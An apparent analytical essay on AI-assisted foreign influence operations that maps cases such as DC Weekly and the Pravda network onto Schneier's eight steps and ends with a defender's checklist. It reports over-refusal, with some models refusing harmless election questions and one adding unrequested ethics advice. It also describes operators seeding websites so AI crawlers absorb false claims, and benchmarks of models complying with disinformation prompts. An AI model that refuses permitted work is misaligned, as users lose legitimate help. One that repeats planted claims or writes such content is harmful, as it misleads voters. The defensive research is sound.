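AI helped with both, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The articles did better because established outlets already had readers. This supports Schneier's 2023 view, although AI may also have helped with distribution by helping the operators get past editors. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. The Daily Kos placement is not evidence of this, because one of the invented journalists posted in the American site's community section, where staff do not review posts before publication.

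A Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI exposed in the same report, reached further and relied less on AI. According to their own internal reports, the operators sent schools in Lima a fake email from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation a 5, the first time it had given that rating. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the articles and the politician's response are better evidence than the operators' reports.

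The same operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Its staff in Latin America apparently did not know that they worked for Russians, and they did much of the research themselves. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, notes that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. But the high rating came from the school story, not from the centre's readership. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, but they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors. None of Schneier's eight steps covers this kind of office work, so an analyst who used only his model would miss the operation's main use of AI.

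OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed material in real outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The 30 do not include any operator who ran an open model.

### Borrowed accounts and chatbots

An operator can also use accounts that already have friends and followers, a practice Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. An organiser sends an instruction through an app, a language model writes a different post for each participant in roughly that person's voice, and the participants publish the posts under their own names. In Schneier's terms they are proxies (step 6), though they know, as their followers do not, that someone has asked them to post.

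This method lets the organiser skip most of step 2 and leaves platforms with no fake accounts to delete. An app called LogiVote, which writes comments for supporters to post, already has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Those sales are evidence that campaigns want the tool, but they don't show that the posts change anyone's mind. Kunst and colleagues also consider the argument that such apps let ordinary citizens pool their influence against elites who already have plenty. That argument makes it harder to say when a platform should step in.

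Chatbots are a newer route for distribution. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated some of the Russia-linked video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Some operators appear to be seeking this effect deliberately. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them. Here AI does help with distribution, but it is AI that the operators don't own and the public already trusts. We can't tell from a single incident how often this works or how many voters saw the answers.

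A cruder campaign ran in the weeks before the same elections. Deepfake celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats, and two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia, as Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) recounts. The campaign used AI at step 3, and its effect on voters is unknown.

### Planning, hiding and denying

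Other cases besides DC Weekly provide evidence of AI use at step 1. OpenAI found that operators behind a campaign about the South China Sea had asked its models to identify niche blogs and less regulated forums in several regions. Accounts linked to the pro-Kremlin outlet Rybar used ChatGPT to draft proposals for covert operations in Africa, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. US officials worried that foreign operators would plan interference in the 2026 midterms in the same way, but *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that it was unclear whether they were doing so. Investigators have seen operators ask for this kind of help but have not shown that a model found a division the operators would otherwise have missed.

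At step 5, AI both helped and hurt the operators of the International Burke Institute. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, argues that AI let them promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to give campaigns away. The giveaway phrase "Svetofor coalition" appeared in an article that OpenAI's models had not written. But the operators' use of ChatGPT also led OpenAI to the institute.

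After the exposure, the institute issued an angry, unsigned statement disputing press coverage. The statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. This is a clear case of step 7, and nothing suggests the operators needed AI for it.

| Step | AI's observed effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cracks | Models score news stories, look for suitable forums and draft proposals | Moderate: seen in several operations, but with no sign that operators choose better targets |
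| 2. Build audiences | Models keep fake outlets and accounts supplied with material | Good for supply, weak for audience: most fake accounts still draw little engagement |
| 3. Seed distortion | Operators produce more slanted articles, fake documents and deepfakes | Fairly good: output measured at DC Weekly, though other things changed at the same time |
| 4. Wrap it in kernels of truth | Models slant real news without a detectable loss of persuasiveness | Fairly good: one site and one survey |
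| 5. Conceal your hand | Rewriting hides copied text and language errors, while leftover prompts and providers' records expose operators | Moderate: several cases, pointing both ways |
| 6. Cultivate proxies | AI-polished articles get into real outlets, and apps write posts for real supporters | Moderate for articles, weak for the apps' effects |
| 7. Deny involvement | None seen | None |
| 8. Play the long game | New sites that used AI followed DC Weekly within months | Weak: AI's share of the speed is unknown |

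## Deciding where to intervene

After matching an operation to the eight steps, an analyst still has to choose which steps to attack and how many. Schneier thinks blocking one step is not enough, while Loth and colleagues think it is. Nimmo and Hutchins expect breaking one link to disrupt at least part of an operation, and breaking many to disrupt it comprehensively.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the defender is trying to stop a single story or a whole campaign. A false story can't persuade anyone if nobody sees it, so one block is enough to stop it. But a campaign publishes many stories, and its operators may need only one of them to succeed.

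### What volume does to the odds

Suppose each item an operator publishes has a 0.001 chance of breaking through, for example if a real news outlet repeats it. If the items succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* items breaks through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each item. That chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 items and 91 per cent if AI raises output to 2,400 items, the same 2.4-fold increase as in daily output at DC Weekly.

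If a defender halves each item's chance of breaking through, the operator still has a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. Getting that down to 10 per cent would mean cutting each item's original chance by about 96 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance per item, and most of DC Weekly's extra articles were backdrop with little chance of breaking through.

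| Situation | Chance of at least one breakthrough | Average number of breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent items | 63% | 1.0 |
| 2,400 independent items | 91% | 2.4 |
| 2,400 items, with the odds halved at one step | 70% | 1.2 |
| 2,400 items, with the odds halved at two steps | 45% | 0.6 |
| 2,400 items on one network, with an even chance of removing it first | 45% | 1.2 |
| 2,400 items on three separate networks, each with an even chance of removal | 62% | 1.2 |

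The fourth row supports Schneier. If an item has to get past a platform's filters and then past an editor, halving its chance at each step cuts its overall chance to a quarter of what it was.

The last two rows drop the assumption that items fail independently, which rarely holds. Items that share accounts or servers can fail together. Removing a shared network half the time produces the same average number of breakthroughs as halving every item's chance, but it is much more likely to leave the operator with none. That is better for the defender if a single breakthrough would do most of the damage, as with a fabricated scandal two days before an election. If the damage adds up item by item, neither approach is better. An operator can reduce the risk of every item failing by splitting the campaign across separate networks, but has to pay for each one.

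*AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025) recommends looking for shared infrastructure even when AI writes every post differently, because an operator can swap models in an afternoon but servers and scheduling software are harder to replace. Signs to look for include reused network proxies, traces of browser automation and accounts that reply at almost the same moment. Olejnik based this advice on experiments with AI personas on a laptop and did not measure how losing its servers affects an operation.

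No single phase is always the best target. In the IO Factory simulations, Olejnik and colleagues ran one campaign to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another to lower trust in public institutions. Simulated opinion moved most during content production in the first campaign and during amplification in the second. Olejnik and colleagues do not claim to estimate real persuasion. The runs also show only when opinion moved, not what would have happened if a defender had blocked that phase.

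### What AI providers can stop

An AI company can train its models to refuse an operator's requests. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with DisElect, a set of 2,200 malicious prompts. The prompts covered writing a false news article, inventing a social media user, posting about the article and replying to the post. Some of the articles gave false information about voting in British towns, and others contained made-up stories about named members of Parliament.

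Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10 per cent of the prompts in either set, although the researchers did not try to trick the models. One reason is that many of the requests look harmless on their own, such as a request to write a Twitter biography for a left-wing resident of a particular town.

Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless election questions, though Gemini did not. All three refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona than a left-wing one, and more often when the false story was about a Labour politician than a Conservative one.

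Williams and colleagues also asked 2,340 people in Britain to distinguish the models' text from human writing. For nine of the 13 models, participants mistook the AI text for human writing more than half the time. The tests ended in June 2024, and the newest model tested was Llama 3.

Later models differ widely. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models from eight providers to write social media posts promoting claims taken from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. In July 2026 the scores ranged from 9.3 per cent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models often added invented details that made a claim more harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but in 35 per cent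 of its responses it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful.

A model can score well simply by avoiding politics, so Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Promoted state-linked claims | Promoted harmless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
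| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

Haiku lost marks on the harmless claims because it kept adding unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, promoted only 24 per cent of a further set of accurate claims critical of China, so censorship probably explains some of its good score. All the prompts were in English, and the benchmark measures whether a model will write a post, not whether the post would persuade anyone.

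For a defender, the worst score matters more than the average, because an operator can choose the most compliant model. Providers also can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, leaked GoLaxy documents indicate that the company has already used an open model from DeepSeek to create its personas, though GoLaxy denies the claims.

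Model refusals make an operation harder to run but seldom stop it. They could even backfire if the operator moves to an open model that nobody monitors. When an operator uses a hosted model, the provider's records are probably more valuable than its refusals, because the records can expose many accounts at once.

### What readers can notice

Labels and literacy lessons both depend on readers. Loth and colleagues collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people about whether news fragments were true and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants recognised AI-written text 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised fake news 68.1 per cent of the time.

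Participants found accurate AI-written text hardest to spot, identifying only 44.6 per cent of it. That suits an operator who fills a website with slanted but largely factual articles and occasionally adds a fabrication. Participants who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Media literacy lessons could easily have the same result if they only teach people to be wary.

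Accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2 per cent over a participant's first ten judgments to 60.9 per cent over judgments 21 to 30. If the drop is real, volume alone could wear readers down even when no single article is convincing. But Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory. Participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so only a minority can have reached the twenty-first, and they may have differed from the people who stopped earlier. The models were also old (the newest was GPT-4o), and readers would probably find current models' text harder to spot.

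People who took more than 34 seconds to answer judged truth correctly 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for people who answered faster. Loth and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users to pause before resharing a post. This is easy enough to try, but they did not test it, and the slower readers may simply have been more careful.

### Do corrections make things worse?

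Later research mostly contradicts Schneier's claim that debunking a false story can amplify it. If he were right, a newspaper that corrected an operator's story would be helping the operator.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, traced the idea that corrections can backfire largely to an unpublished study of a flu vaccine flyer. Half an hour after reading the flyer's list of myths and facts, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. Ecker and colleagues then ran three experiments with 1,718 participants, using claims that few people would have heard before. A week later, people who had seen a false claim only in its correction did not, overall, hold stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen the claim.

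However, corrections may backfire when readers distrust them. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used short news reports, one of which said that a footballer's absence was not due to a failed drug test. These corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week. In a third experiment, the researchers chose scenarios in which readers would doubt the correction, and found mixed evidence that it could backfire. A government that denies a rumour without offering evidence, to people who already distrust it, may face the same risk.

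The lead researcher of the DC Weekly study tested corrections during the Paris Olympics. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, France and South Africa false claims about the Games, followed by fact-checks. Three weeks later, participants were no more likely, and on average no less likely, to believe the corrected claims than false claims that were new to them. The corrections had little lasting benefit overall, although they did help with two of the six claims.

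There was one small side effect: participants who had already seen a claim corrected estimated that about two more of every 100 fellow citizens would believe it. The effect was concentrated among Americans and was not significant for any single claim. It still matters because an operator who wants to spread distrust benefits when people think their neighbours believe false claims.

The benefit of corrections is less settled. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. However, a review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cites a meta-analysis that found corrections had no significant effect for misinformation about science. The consensus statement also recommends explaining why a claim is wrong,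 but the review cites evidence that false beliefs persisted more strongly after detailed debunking.

Fear that a correction will backfire is therefore a poor reason for an editor to stay silent about a false story that is already spreading. But if only the operator's own accounts have repeated the story, there are few false beliefs to correct, and the editor's time is better spent elsewhere.

### Takedowns and attribution after the American cuts

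There is much less evidence about takedowns and attribution. Schneier cites US Cyber Command's action during the 2018 midterms as a successful disruption but gives no measure of what it achieved. The number of accounts a platform removes does not show how many people the operation would otherwise have reached. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, similar sites appeared within months, so exposure may have delayed the operators without stopping them.

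Both defences also need someone to carry them out. The US government built much of its capacity for this between 2017 and 2019, according to Lawfare. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force, the Department of Homeland Security gained the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the Director of National Intelligence.

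The second Trump administration has dismantled most of this. The FBI closed its task force early in the term. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, whose office had already cut more than 500 staff, announced plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The office has since given many of the centre's duties to other offices, which the Brennan Center says has fragmented the work. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes the centre as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference in American institutions and elections.

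CISA eventually fired or transferred all its election specialists, ProPublica reports. In the same report, a Homeland Security spokesperson defended the changes, saying the agency had strayed from its legal mission into "electioneering". In 2024 CISA had run an election war room and exchanged intelligence with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 midterms, the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Cooperation with companies has also weakened, DiMolfetta reported in October in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026).

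The National Security Agency and Cyber Command still work against foreign influence, and the NSA named an election lead for 2026, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. But Schneier's defences at steps 5 and 7 depend on intelligence agencies, and American defenders can no longer count on those agencies' help. AI companies, platforms and outside researchers can still expose operations, but only with evidence they gather themselves.

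### A checklist for choosing

1. **Decide which outcome would do the most harm.** If it is one breakthrough, such as a forged document on the evening news, give priority to whatever could stop every item at once. If the harm builds up gradually, lowering the success rate of each item is also worthwhile.
2. **List what the items share.** Look for common servers, accounts, posting software, invented journalists and outlets that keep publishing them. Attack the shared part that would take the operator longest to replace.
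3. **Find out whether the operator uses a hosted model.** If so, send the evidence to the provider and ask what else its records show. If the model runs locally, concentrate on distribution and the audience.
4. **Check how far the story has travelled.** While it is confined to the operator's accounts, work with the platforms. Once real outlets or politicians repeat it, publish a correction with the evidence, preferably from a source the audience trusts.
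5. **Choose at least two defences that won't fail for the same reason.** Two filters that both look for leftover prompts will miss the same articles. A filter and a warning to local editors probably won't.
6. **Give each action to someone who can carry it out now.** An old plan may name a government office that has closed.
7. **Save the evidence, then act and set a date to review the results.** A takedown warns the operator and may remove posts that investigators still need.

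At the review, finding fewer fake accounts is weak evidence of success, since the operator may have become better at hiding them. It is more useful to check whether real people and outlets are still picking up the material.

If articles keep appearing at the same rate after a provider closes the operator's accounts, the operator is probably using another model, and closing more accounts will achieve little. If a removed network returns within days on the same servers, the platform has removed only the part that is easiest to replace. If an invented journalist's work reappears under a new byline, editors need to check identities, because a list of known fake names will always be out of date.

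A correction is likely to fail when people argue about who issued it and ignore the evidence. Another messenger may do better. Attribution can fail even when everyone accepts it, if the coverage makes a small operation look powerful. In that case, the defender should publish how few people the operation reached.
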